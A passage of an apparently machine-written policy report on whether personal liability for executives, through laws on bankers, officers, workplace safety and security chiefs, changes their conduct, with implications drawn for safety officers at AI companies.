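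Marriage law affected how much a banker could lose. Traditionally, a wife's money became her husband's when they married, so his creditors could take it. New England states then passed laws that let a wife keep her own property and protected it from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married afterwards. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have similar jobs and similarly rich wives, but the household of the one who married before the law changed had much more to lose.

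Suppose a banker and his wife each brought $20,000 to their marriage, and his bank failed and left him owing $30,000. The household would lose the full $30,000 if they had married before the law changed, but only his $20,000 if they had married after it.

Banks whose managers married after a change in the law that reduced their personal liability took more risk. They borrowed more relative to their capital, were slower to admit losses, and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878. The effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen most. Koudijs and colleagues found no evidence that limiting liability led to more investment.

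This design has a big advantage over the studies of Sarbanes-Oxley because it compares people with more and less at stake during the same years. Legislators also passed the laws to protect wives, not to influence banks. The main weakness is that wedding dates were not random. Bankers who married later were generally younger, and young bankers may take more risks anyway. But age alone would not easily explain why the effects were largest where liability fell most.

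How much this applies to an AI company is less clear. These banks were small, one or two managers made most of the decisions, and banks failed often enough for managers to take the danger seriously. An AI executive who thinks a catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening may not worry much about being personally liable for it.

### Nevada's protection for officers

In 2001, Nevada reduced personal liability by making company officers much harder to sue. According to the National Law Review's *Nevada Exculpation Statute Leads To Dismissal Of Claims Against Erstwhile Officer* (2014), an officer owes the company damages only if they breached their duty to it and the breach involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, so even gross carelessness is not enough. In 2013 a federal judge in California relied on the statute to dismiss a Nevada company's claim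 against one of its former officers.

Donelson and Yust, in *Litigation Risk and Agency Costs* (2014), compared changes at Nevada companies after the new law with changes at companies elsewhere over the same period. Nevada companies lost value, especially those whose investors already had little protection. Their operating performance got worse, and they had to correct errors in their accounts more often.

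The increase in errors is the most relevant result for AI. The law still punished officers for fraud but no longer for carelessness, and the errors that became more common were honest mistakes. If the same is true of safety work, a law that punishes only officers who knowingly sign false statements would do little to stop teams from testing the wrong version of a model.

The weakness is that companies choose where to incorporate. Dammann (2020) summarises an argument by the legal scholar Michal Barzuza that lax law lets the companies most in need of strict rules avoid them by incorporating in Nevada. If such companies moved there after 2001, the average Nevada company would have got worse even if no officer changed their behaviour. Comparing changes over time helps account for Nevada companies that were always badly run, but not for badly run companies that arrived later. The new law also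 came just before Sarbanes-Oxley and during a stock market crash, either of which could have affected Nevada's companies differently from others.

*Nevada v. Delaware* (2024) describes how Nevada has since responded to looser rules in Delaware with even greater protection for controlling shareholders, and how Texas has joined the competition. An AI company that found Delaware's duty of oversight too demanding could move to one of these states, so a state's company law is a poor place for a safety duty that developers would rather avoid. A federal law, or a state law like California's that applies wherever a developer is based, wouldn't have this problem.

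### Does insurance make officers less careful?

Insurance can reduce what an officer stands to lose, even if the law stays the same. Most US companies don't have to disclose how much liability insurance they buy for their directors and officers, but many Canadian companies do. In 2011 Chen Lin, Micah Officer and Hong Zou published a study of takeovers by companies listed in Toronto. When a company with more insurance announced a takeover, its share price did worse. These companies also tended to pay more for their targets, and their deals seemed to create less value.

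This finding is what we would expect if insured executives worried less about lawsuits over bad deals. But executives planning a risky takeover also have a good reason to buy more insurance first, and the study can't fully rule out that they did. It also provides no evidence about safety, because a skipped safety test usually hurts nobody, while a bad takeover hurts shareholders, who can sue and involve the insurer.

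### Stake, clarity and enforcement

The table compares the four main changes by how much the individual could lose, how clear the duty was, and how likely the loss was.

| Change | Personal stake | Clarity of duty | Likelihood of enforcement | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US officers sign accounts from 2002 | Up to 20 years in prison, but only for knowing falsehoods | High | Low for prison, higher for civil claims | Researchers disagree |
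| Britain names senior managers from 2016 | Fines and an industry ban | High on who is responsible, lower on what counts as reasonable | Low for penalties, though supervisors ask about responsibilities often | Managers report improvement, with little outside evidence |
| New England limits bankers' liability in the 1800s | Household wealth, reduced for newly married bankers | High: pay if the bank fails | High once a bank failed | Banks took more risk |
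| Nevada limits officers' liability in 2001 | Damages for carelessness, largely removed | Lower: little duty to be careful that a court would enforce | Very low without intent | Companies performed worse and made more errors |

The evidence is strongest that the size of the personal stake affects conduct. Conduct got worse in both studies where the law reduced that stake, and in New England it got worse in proportion to the reduction. However, both studies measure the effect of reducing liability. Adding liability to a job that never had any could have a smaller effect, or cause people to avoid the job.

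A large personal stake probably changes behaviour only if enforcement is likely. Executives face much heavier punishment under Sarbanes-Oxley than any New England banker did, but its prison terms depend on proof of knowledge that prosecutors rarely have. The bankers had to pay if their bank failed, whatever they had known. None of these studies examined a change in enforcement with the stake held constant, so we can't say how much each contributed.

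The effect of clarity is the hardest to judge. The British regime is best at making responsibilities clear, and the surveys suggest that managers now know what they are responsible for, but nobody has shown that this knowledge made British banks safer. Clear responsibilities do make enforcement easier, since the PRA could not have fined Abarca without first establishing that TSB's supplier was his responsibility. For AI companies, easier enforcement may be a good enough reason to require written statements of responsibility, which cost little, even if the statements change nothing on their own.

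## Did personal liability make hazardous industries safer?

Food, mining and construction resemble frontier AI more than banking does, because a careless decision in these industries can kill people. Governments have long punished individual executives in these industries for safety failures, sometimes without having to prove that the executive knew anything was wrong, but it is much less clear whether this saved lives.

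### Guilty without knowing

The broadest American rule is the responsible corporate officer doctrine. It lets a court convict an officer of a food or drug offence that the officer had the power to prevent or correct, even if the officer did not know about it.

The doctrine comes from the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or impure. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich, although nobody had shown that he knew about the shipments. The justices upheld the conviction by five votes to four because he had a "responsible share" in the business that shipped the drugs. The majority argued mainly that customers could not check their own medicine, whereas managers could at least find out what they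 were selling.

Justice Frank Murphy objected that guilt is personal and that Congress had never clearly extended this crime to company officers. The majority declined to define which employees had a responsible share, and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

The court was more precise in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was chief executive of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse in late 1971 and contaminated food there in March 1972. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". After receiving a letter about the Baltimore warehouse, he had asked the company's head of legal affairs about it, who told him that the local manager was dealing with the problem.

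This did not protect Park from conviction, because prosecutors had to show only that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. The Philadelphia letter weakened his defence because it gave him reason to doubt the people handling sanitation, who were almost the same at both warehouses. He was fined $50 on each of five counts.

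An officer can still argue that they were "powerless". If they produce some evidence of this, the government must disprove the claim beyond reasonable doubt. Suppose it were a crime of this kind to release an AI model without the tests its framework requires. In the Thursday case, the chief executive could have delayed the release and would probably be guilty. A safety officer without the authority to stop the release would have a good defence. The doctrine therefore tends to punish people who had control, and economists would want those people to be liable.

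Penalties have grown since Park's $250 fine, and a first offence now carries up to a year in prison. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick pleaded guilty, as responsible officers, to misbranding the painkiller OxyContin. They paid $34.5 million between them, and the government barred them from federal health programmes for 12 years, though an appeals court later told it to justify the length of the ban. In 2015 a judge sentenced two executives of the egg producer Quality Egg to three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors accepted that they had no evidence either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

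### Officer duties in Australia, Britain and South Korea

Australia's model workplace safety law, which most of the country adopted in 2012 and 2013, makes officers personally responsible for exercising due diligence to make sure the business meets its safety obligations. Officers must keep their knowledge of safety up to date, understand the hazards of the business, provide money and procedures to control them, make sure that reports of danger get a prompt response, and verify that all this happens in practice. An officer who set up a procedure for matching model versions but never checked whether anyone followed it would fail that last requirement.

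An Australian officer can break this duty even if nobody gets hurt, but industrial manslaughter offences apply only after a death. Six Australian states and territories introduced these offences from 2017 onwards, with maximum penalties such as 25 years in prison, according to the NSW Parliament's *Industrial manslaughter laws*. That paper counted four successful prosecutions. In one, a Queensland court sentenced Jeffrey Owens to five years in prison, suspended after 18 months. A generator had fallen from a moving forklift and crushed a worker, according to the law firm Holding Redlich. New South Wales and Tasmania have since adopted offences too, and Tasmania's covers officers, according to WorkSafe Tasmania.

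According to the NSW Parliament's summary, critics of industrial manslaughter offences argue that existing crimes were sufficient and that punishing outcomes interferes with a system designed to control risks. They have a point, because one manager can face a modest fine when a load falls on an empty floor, while an equally careless manager faces a long prison term when it falls on a worker. The law also varies from state to state, and Neilson (2026), in *The problems with Australia's industrial manslaughter laws*, reports that lawyers struggle to navigate it with confidence.

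If a company commits an offence under Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, section 37 makes a director or manager guilty too if the offence happened with their consent or connivance, or was attributable to their neglect. Neglect can include failing to ask questions when something should have prompted them. Britain's separate crime of corporate manslaughter applies only to organisations.

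South Korea adopted the harshest of these laws. Its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021) took effect in January 2022 and punishes "responsible managing officers" whose failures in safety management lead to casualties.

| Rule | What a prosecutor must show about the officer | Does someone have to get hurt? | Prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| US responsible corporate officer doctrine | Power to prevent or correct the violation, and failure to use it | No | Up to one year for a first food or drug offence |
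| Australian due diligence duty | Failure to take reasonable steps | No | Up to five years in the original model law, but only for recklessness |
| Australian industrial manslaughter | Usually serious negligence or recklessness that caused a death | Yes | Up to 25 years in some states |
| British section 37 | Consent, connivance or neglect | No, but the company must have committed an offence | Up to two years |
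| South Korean act | Failure to carry out safety duties, which led to the accident | Yes | At least one year for a death, unless the court only imposes a fine |

### Two prosecutions

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Inspectors had found hundreds of violations at the mine in the previous year, and Don Blankenship, chief executive of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, had received daily reports of them. Prosecutors charged him with conspiring to break mine safety rules and with lying to investors and regulators after the explosion about the company's safety record. They did not charge him with causing the explosion.

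Proof of what a chief executive knew is usually scarce, but Blankenship had secretly recorded his own telephone calls. In one, he worried about how an internal memo on safety violations would look in court if a miner died. Even with this evidence, the jury convicted him in December 2015 only of a misdemeanor, conspiring to wilfully violate safety standards. He received the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, which was about five days of his 2009 pay. The mine's superintendent and its head of security, who had been convicted earlier, received longer prison terms.

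The jury acquitted him of the charges of lying, which could have brought far more prison time. The disputed statements included claims that Massey did not condone violations and that it strove to comply with all regulations at all times. The jurors did not have to explain their verdict, but it is hard to prove that a company did not strive to comply.

Stewart Parnell owned the Peanut Corporation of America, whose products caused a salmonella outbreak in 2008 and 2009 that sickened more than 700 people and was linked to nine deaths. The company had sent customers certificates saying certain lots were free of salmonella when laboratories had found it in them or had not tested them. In 2014 a jury convicted Parnell of conspiracy, fraud and other felonies, and a judge later sentenced him to 28 years in prison. The quality assurance manager, Mary Wilkerson, received five years for obstructing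 the investigation.

Parnell's sentence was 28 times as long as Blankenship's, although fewer people died in Parnell's case. The main reason is that prosecutors could prove felony fraud, for which American sentences depend heavily on how much money the victims lost. This was easier to prove because each certificate made a specific claim about a specific lot, which investigators could check against the laboratory's records. Emails also showed that Parnell wanted products shipped. The certificates were much like one stating that an AI company ran a given test on a given version of a model.

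Neither company could have taken the punishment in place of its executive. The Peanut Corporation went bankrupt within weeks of the outbreak becoming public, so a heavier company fine would have achieved nothing. But both cases are better evidence of how to win a conviction than of whether other executives became more careful.

### Injuries before and after officer duties

Australia offers one of the few chances to compare places with and without a new set of officer duties, because Victoria and Western Australia did not adopt the model law when the others did. In *Do standardised workplace health and safety laws and increased enforcement activities reduce*, Bilgrami, Cutler and Sinha (2021) compared the change from before to after adoption in the two groups of states and territories, using a national household survey that asks people whether they spent time on workers' compensation in the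 past year.

The chance of receiving compensation fell by 0.9 percentage points more where the law had changed. In construction, it fell by 2.9 to 3.6 points more. These effects are large, since only 1.2% of the whole sample received compensation in 2014. The 0.9-point estimate is imprecise, however, as its p-value of 0.047 implies a plausible range from almost no effect to about 1.8 points.

It is unclear how much of this came from the duty on officers. The same reform roughly doubled the highest maximum penalty, gave unions more rights to enter workplaces and widened employers' duties. Regulators also visited more workplaces. In New South Wales and Queensland, the reform made prosecutions harder in one respect, because defendants no longer had to prove that they had done everything practicable. New South Wales also cut its compensation benefits at about the same time, which would reduce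 claims even if injuries did not fall. Bilgrami and colleagues planned a check that excludes the state, and they acknowledge that employers facing higher penalties may have discouraged claims. Compensation claims also exclude deaths.

South Korea's law is a closer test of personal punishment, because that was its main purpose. It first covered workplaces with at least 50 employees and large construction projects, which left smaller ones for comparison. Park, Woo and Lee compared the two groups from 2017 to 2023 and found no statistically significant national reduction in injuries or deaths, though occupational disease rates fell significantly in construction. That result is a little odd, because many occupational diseases take years to develop. It was also one of several outcomes they tested.

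The Korean study covers only two years under the law, and small firms knew that it would soon apply to them. If they improved their safety early, the comparison would understate the law's effect. Courts had also barely begun to apply the law, so executives in 2023 could not have known how large a threat it posed. A quarry collapse two days after the law took effect became known as the first case under it, but the chairman of Sampyo, which owned the quarry, did not get a verdict until February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily, the court acquitted him because prosecutors could not prove that he had ordered or condoned the dangerous digging method.

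Asia Business Daily's *Both CEO and CSO Can Be Indicted* describes how some companies had prepared for the law by appointing a chief safety officer in the hope of protecting the chief executive. This may not work, because investigators look at who really held authority. But the appointments suggest that a company's first response to personal liability can be to shift it to someone else.

Total workplace deaths in Korea have fallen since the law began, but this is weak evidence that the law worked. *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022) shows that the death rate had already dropped from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021. Deaths fell again from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023, according to the Kyunghyang Shinmun. Daum News' *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* reports that some analysts gave the law part of the credit,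 but the government held back from that conclusion. Deaths may also have fallen because there was less building work. Bizhankook notes that construction starts fell by about 24% in 2023.

There seems to be no convincing before-and-after study of Australia's manslaughter offences, or of the American doctrine.

### What the reviews of corporate deterrence cover

Researchers have studied company fines and inspections far more than personal liability, and evidence about the former is easily mistaken for evidence about the latter. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) searched 41 databases and other sources and found 265 eligible studies of how laws, punishments and regulation affect corporate offending. They grouped similar studies and calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen were in the direction of less crime, but only four of those were statistically significant,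 and none of the 25 effects was strong. If these measures had no effect, chance alone would produce at least 16 results out of 25 in that direction about 11% of the time.

Punishment alone was barely correlated with reduced offending. The average correlation was 0.03 across 11 studies of individuals, with a plausible range from −0.08 to 0.14, and 0.08 across ten studies of companies. Neither result was statistically significant. Studies with weaker designs tended to find larger effects, which is a reason to doubt the encouraging results.

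This does not show that personal liability fails. Simpson and colleagues put company fines, criminal convictions and prison terms for managers in one category, so their average doesn't reveal the effect of each. Their "individual" results are grouped by who broke the law, not by who was punished. Many of the studies also asked people what they would do in a hypothetical situation, where they faced no risk of prison.

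Combinations of measures, such as prosecution and inspection, did better. Their average correlation with less crime was about 0.1 for both individuals and companies, which is small but statistically significant. A follow-up, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016), used 80 effects from 58 studies and again found that only combinations deterred consistently. This may be because a penalty has little effect unless someone is likely to discover the violation. However, the companies that faced several measures at once may have differed from the rest in other ways.

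### Inspections and company fines

The evidence is much firmer for workplace inspections. *A systematic literature review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety* (Tompa, Kalcevich and colleagues, 2016) screened 11,947 references and kept 43 studies. A summary from the Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian research centre where Tompa works, reports strong evidence that inspections reduce injuries when they lead to a citation or penalty, and moderate evidence that inspections without a penalty have no effect. The first inspection improved compliance the most.

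One American study that Bilgrami and colleagues cite found that inspections with penalties cut injuries by an average of 19% to 24% a year at medium-sized workplaces. Employers usually pay these penalties. American workplace fines are often only a few thousand dollars, so the money probably explains little of the effect. Managers also learn from a citation exactly which hazard to fix and that an inspector may return.

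The mere possibility of an inspection had less effect. Moderate evidence indicated that new safety laws did not reduce injuries, but the studies of new laws varied, and some may have ended too early to detect a reduction. Smoking bans were an exception and clearly reduced exposure to smoke. Tompa suggests that clear rules work better when it is easy to see whether a workplace complies.

### Naming the company in the newspapers

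Public exposure can also work without a penalty for any individual. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator. From 2009 the agency generally publicised penalties above a cutoff, which was $40,000 in most regions. A workplace with a $41,000 penalty is probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, so comparing what happened around each isolates the effect of publicity fairly well.

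After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries fell too. Johnson estimated that the regulator would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. Employers seemed to fear their workers' reaction, since the effect was stronger where workers had more bargaining power.

This is better evidence than anything available on officer duties, but the press releases exposed companies, and naming the responsible executive might have added to the effect or made no difference. A study of American mines comes slightly closer to testing personal responsibility. After Upper Big Branch, Congress required listed mining companies to include their safety records in the financial reports that their chief executives certify. Hans Christensen and colleagues found that, compared with other mines,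 citations at these companies' mines fell by 11% and injuries by 13%. The records were already public elsewhere, so greater attention from investors probably explains much of the change, and the study can't show whether the executive's signature contributed.

### Why rare disasters make the effect hard to measure

All these studies count fairly common events, but chance can still hide a real effect or create a false one. If deaths occur independently, a country that expects about 600 workplace deaths in a year will often see 25 more or fewer by chance. The fall of 46 in Korea between 2022 and 2023 is only about 1.3 times the typical random difference between two such years. The numbers for a single industry vary much more, proportionally. In the first quarter of 2026, total Korean workplace deaths fell by 17.5% from a year earlier while deaths in manufacturing rose by 79%, according to *S.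 Korea* (Kim, 2026).

Legislators often act just after an unusually bad year, which can also make a law look more effective than it is. Queensland's manslaughter law followed two accidents in October 2016 that together killed six people. If a state that normally has 40 workplace deaths a year passes a strict law after a year with 52, a return to 40 would be a 23% fall even if the law had no effect.

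Catastrophes are far harder to study. Suppose there are ten frontier developers, each with a 2% chance of a disaster in any year, and a law on officer liability would halve that chance. Over ten years, we would expect two disasters without the law and one with it. The chance of seeing none would be 13% without the law and 37% with it. A researcher who began with even odds that the law works, and then saw no disasters in those ten years, should be only about 73% confident that it does. Detecting the effect reliably by the usual statistical standards would take roughly 2,300 company-years with the law and as many without it, which for ten companies means 230 years of each.

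Researchers therefore count smaller events, such as minor injuries or rule violations, and hope that they share causes with disasters, which sometimes they don't. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. But managers could infer little about the risk of an explosion from having fewer slips and falls.

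For AI, the useful small events would be ones that could plausibly come before a catastrophe, such as a release without a required test or an agent that gets past its restrictions. Regulators could compare how often these events were reported before and after an officer duty took effect. But most reports would come from the companies themselves, and officers who face punishment for incidents may report fewer of them. A fall in reported incidents could therefore mean either that the companies had become safer or that they were reporting less.

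## Does personal liability drive officers to hide problems or quit?

Besides underreporting, critics worry that personal liability will lead officers to produce paperwork to protect themselves, that good people will refuse the job, and that someone who could not have prevented a failure will be blamed for it. Cybersecurity is a good field in which to look for these effects because US authorities have taken legal action against two heads of security whose work resembled an AI safety officer's.

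### What Joe Sullivan hid at Uber

Uber hired Joe Sullivan, a former federal prosecutor, as chief security officer in 2015, while the FTC was investigating a data breach from the previous year. In November 2016 he testified to the FTC under oath. Ten days later he learned that hackers had got in again through the same weakness and taken records on about 57 million users and drivers, according to *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Sentenced To Three Years’ Probation*, a release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California.

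Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out". Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed, but didn't tell Uber's general counsel. He also approved new statements to the FTC that the company's stored data was encrypted, when some of it was not. In 2017 he told the next chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the hackers had downloaded nothing. Khosrowshahi discovered the truth, fired him and made the breach public.

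In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision (concealing a felony one knows about). Prosecutors wanted 15 months in prison, according to KTVU's *Former Uber exec sentenced for covering up data breach* (2023). The judge instead imposed three years' probation, a $50,000 fine and 200 hours of community service. Axios' *Ex-Uber security chief gets probation for concealing 2016 data breach* (2023) reports that the case was probably the first criminal prosecution of a security executive for mishandling a breach, and that it split the profession.

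In *United States of America v. Joseph Sullivan* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions. Sullivan argued that the agreement had retroactively made the hackers' access lawful, but the court held that permission must exist at the time of access. He also argued that the jury should have been required to decide whether he personally had a duty to tell the FTC. The court did not resolve that question, because Uber had such a duty and the jury must have found that Sullivan wilfully caused Uber to break it. An AI safety officer could therefore commit a crime by hiding a problem that the company must report, even if the officer has no personal duty to report it.

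The Justice Department accepted that obstruction requires a link between the concealment and an official proceeding, according to MLex's *US DOJ opposes high court review of Uber security officer's conviction* (2026), though it denied that Sullivan's case raised the issue. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026). If no agency is investigating the company in the Thursday case, an officer who hides the outdated intrusion test probably doesn't commit obstruction.

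No court punished Sullivan for the breach itself. Fear of personal liability for the breach also explains the cover-up poorly, since security chiefs had little reason to expect such liability in 2016. He seems to have been protecting Uber's position with the FTC, and perhaps his own testimony. Officers can evidently hide problems even when they don't expect to be punished personally for the problems themselves.

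### Timothy Brown and the SolarWinds security statement

SolarWinds sells software for managing computer networks. In December 2020 it learned that hackers, whom the US government later linked to Russian intelligence, had hidden malicious code in its updates. Thousands of customers, including federal agencies, had installed the updates. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and Timothy Brown, who had led its security work. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which filed a brief supporting the defendants, says in *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* that the SEC had never before brought intentional fraud charges over cybersecurity disclosures.

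According to the SEC, the company promised strong passwords and tight access controls in a statement on its website while Brown was warning colleagues that critical assets were in "a very vulnerable state". The SEC also accused the company of having poor controls and of playing down the attack afterwards. Brown had signed sub-certifications about security for the company's reports.

In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case. He thought the claims about the company's announcements after the attack relied on hindsight, and he rejected the SEC's theory that weak cybersecurity was a failure of accounting controls. He let the fraud claim over the website statement proceed against both SolarWinds and Brown. That claim was about misleading investors, so the SEC could have brought it even without the attack.

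No jury heard that claim. The two sides reached a settlement in principle in July 2025, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025), and in November the SEC dropped the case permanently. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) cites the 2024 ruling and the agency's discretion, and adds that the decision does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. Brown paid no penalty, but he had spent two years as a defendant in a fraud case, which might worry someone considering a similar job almost as much as the risk of losing in court.

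Brown's case gives more reason than Sullivan's to worry that liability encourages concealment, because the SEC used Brown's candid internal warnings as evidence against him. An AI safety officer might decide it is safer to mention the outdated test in person than in an email. A law could counter this by counting a written warning to superiors in the officer's favour. That protection should end if the officer then helps the company publish a statement that contradicts the warning. Otherwise, the law would reward officers for writing one honest memo and then going along with a false statement.

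### When hiding a problem pays

Once a breach has happened, a heavier penalty for the breach makes an officer more tempted to hide it, while a heavier penalty for lying about it makes them less tempted.

Suppose, for illustration, that an officer has skipped a required test and there is a 30% chance that someone will find out if the officer says nothing. An officer who hides the breach and gets caught faces one penalty for skipping the test and another for hiding it.

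| Rule | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million for the breach, $5 million more for lying | $5 million | $3 million | Hide |
| Same, but prompt disclosure cuts the breach penalty to $2 million | $2 million | $3 million | Disclose |
| $5 million for the breach, $15 million more for lying | $5 million | $6 million | Disclose |

Credit for disclosure can encourage officers to skip the test. An officer deciding whether to skip it will expect to choose the cheaper of disclosing and lying afterward, which costs $3 million under the original rule but only $2 million with the credit. If skipping the test would bring a $2.5 million bonus, the credit makes skipping worthwhile. The heavier penalty for lying avoids this problem because it raises the expected cost of skipping to $5 million.

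If the chance of detection is only 10%, the extra penalty for lying would have to exceed $45 million, which few officers could pay. A regulator that rarely finds hidden problems therefore probably has to offer credit. It can limit the damage by offering credit only for mistakes the officer did not plan.

### Protected incident reports in aviation

Aviation offers credit on roughly those terms. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident, and United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The FAA soon set up a reporting programme. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA has collected the reports since 1976.

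Pilots, controllers and mechanics can report what went wrong to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. If someone reports a violation to NASA within ten days and the FAA learns of it some other way, the FAA can still record the violation but will not fine them or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

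NASA has received more than two million reports, but we don't know how many would have been filed without legal protection. The number of reports also rose enormously over decades in which that protection hardly changed, so other causes, such as more traffic and easier filing, must explain much of the growth.

Denmark provides a better test. Until 2001, Danish air traffic controllers who reported their own errors risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports. A law then made reports confidential and protected the people who filed them. Reports to the country's air traffic control service rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. A rise that large is unlikely to be chance, but the law also made it an offence not to report, so we can't tell how much of the rise came from protection. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer.

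Aviation reporting rules mainly protect the people closest to the mistake, and an AI law could do the same. An engineer who tested the wrong version and promptly reported it would be safe from punishment, but an officer who suppressed the report could still be punished. Regulators would have to let some careless engineers go unpunished, which seems a small sacrifice for learning that teams often test old versions.

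### Paperwork to protect the officer

An officer who might have to defend a decision in court years later will want a record of every check, useful or not. Some British bank managers complained of this, but the best data come from medicine. David Studdert and colleagues surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits, and reported in 2005 that 93% practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering unnecessary scans. Doctors who wanted cheaper insurance had a reason to exaggerate, but hospital bills show a similar pattern. In *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996), Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan studied elderly heart patients and found that laws limiting doctors' liability cut spending by 5% to 9%, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications.

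Some defensive work would be welcome at an AI company. Repeating an intrusion test that was probably fine takes a few days, which is worthwhile if the repeat occasionally finds something terrible. Defensive work is wasteful when it produces memos that nobody reads or reviews that can't change a decision.

With a reasonable steps defence, officers can know when they have done enough, but the defence depends on courts judging accurately whether they took care. Polinsky and Shavell conceded the same about punishing only negligence. Suppose a serious incident has a 10% chance of happening under a careless officer and a 4% chance under a careful one, and the penalty is $20 million. Under strict liability, being careful cuts the officer's expected penalty from $2 million to $800,000, a saving of $1.2 million. If courts always accept the defence from careful officers and never from careless ones,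 being careful saves the whole $2 million, so a defence applied accurately strengthens deterrence.

But if half of careless officers can escape liability by producing an impressive file, being careful saves an officer only $1 million. On these figures, the defence deters carelessness less than strict liability does once more than 40% of careless officers escape this way.

A safe harbour is a more predictable version, in which the law lists specific steps and clears any officer who took them. The list might require a log showing that the tested and released versions match, and proof that the board received every written objection. Officers would keep fewer pointless records because they would know which ones matter. But they would have little reason to look for dangers that are not on the list, and in AI the list would go out of date quickly. Denying protection to officers who ignored a specific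 warning would help, but it would make the safe harbour somewhat less predictable.

### Who will take the job?

The clearest evidence that liability drives people away comes from India. A law that took effect in April 2014 made independent directors, who sit on a board but do not run the company, personally liable for wrongdoing that they knew about and consented to, or that happened when they had not acted diligently. It also barred companies from indemnifying them for that liability. *Does Personal Liability Deter Individuals from Serving as Independent Directors?* (Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen, 2021) studied companies on India's National Stock Exchange before and after the change.

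The share of independent directors leaving their boards rose from 10.2% in the year before the law to 13.9% in its first year. Resignations rose from 6.9% to 10.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the increase. Turnover among inside directors, whose liability had not changed, did not rise significantly. The average board had about 4.7 independent directors, so the increase amounts to about one extra departure for every six boards. Turnover among independent directors fell to 8.6% the following year, so the increase appears to have been temporary.

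Which directors left matters more than how many did. Before the reform, directors with accounting, finance or law degrees were less likely than others to leave, but afterwards they became more likely to. Departures also rose more at companies that had broken stock exchange rules, where a good director would be most useful. The market's reactions to the replacements implied a 1.16% fall in company value. But directors who often missed meetings also left, and those who stayed attended more often.

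India changed other rules for directors at about the same time, including new limits on eligibility and a requirement for at least one woman on each board. These took effect in October 2014, and most of the extra departures came in the six months before. Naaraayanan and Meisner Nielsen tested whether several of these changes explained the departures and concluded that none did. However, turnover had been rising for years before the law. Liability probably caused some of the departures, though perhaps not all.

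American evidence on company directors is mixed. *Director Liability Protection and the Quality of Independent Directors* finds that companies recruited better directors after a 1999 court ruling made shareholder suits harder to bring, but only among some candidates. By contrast, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Litigation Risk and the Independent Director Labor Market* (2019) reports that after a Delaware ruling increased the risk of lawsuits over directors' pay, companies added better-qualified people to the committees that set that pay, perhaps because expertise helps to avoid lawsuits. Directors may also overestimate the danger. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found that outside directors have rarely paid anything from their own pockets.

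A full-time safety officer has more information than these directors and is usually paid much more. In India, departures rose mainly at companies that paid their directors little, which suggests that higher pay can solve part of the problem. If an AI safety officer faced a 1% chance each year of losing $10 million, an extra $100,000 a year would cover the expected loss. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue. Pay compensates less well for the risk of prison or a career-ending ban, and a large premium may attract people who don't take the risk seriously. Careful candidates need to believe that being careful will protect them, so an accurate reasonable steps defence probably helps recruitment more than higher pay does.

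### Blaming someone without the power to prevent it

Prosecutors charged Sullivan but not Kalanick, and the judge at Sullivan's sentencing openly wondered why. The SEC sued Brown but not SolarWinds's chief executive or finance chief. Neither case proves scapegoating, since Sullivan did mislead people and Brown's superiors may have known less than he did. But specialists leave more evidence of what they knew, because their job is to find problems, and this makes them easier to prosecute or sue than the executives who decide whether to fix them.

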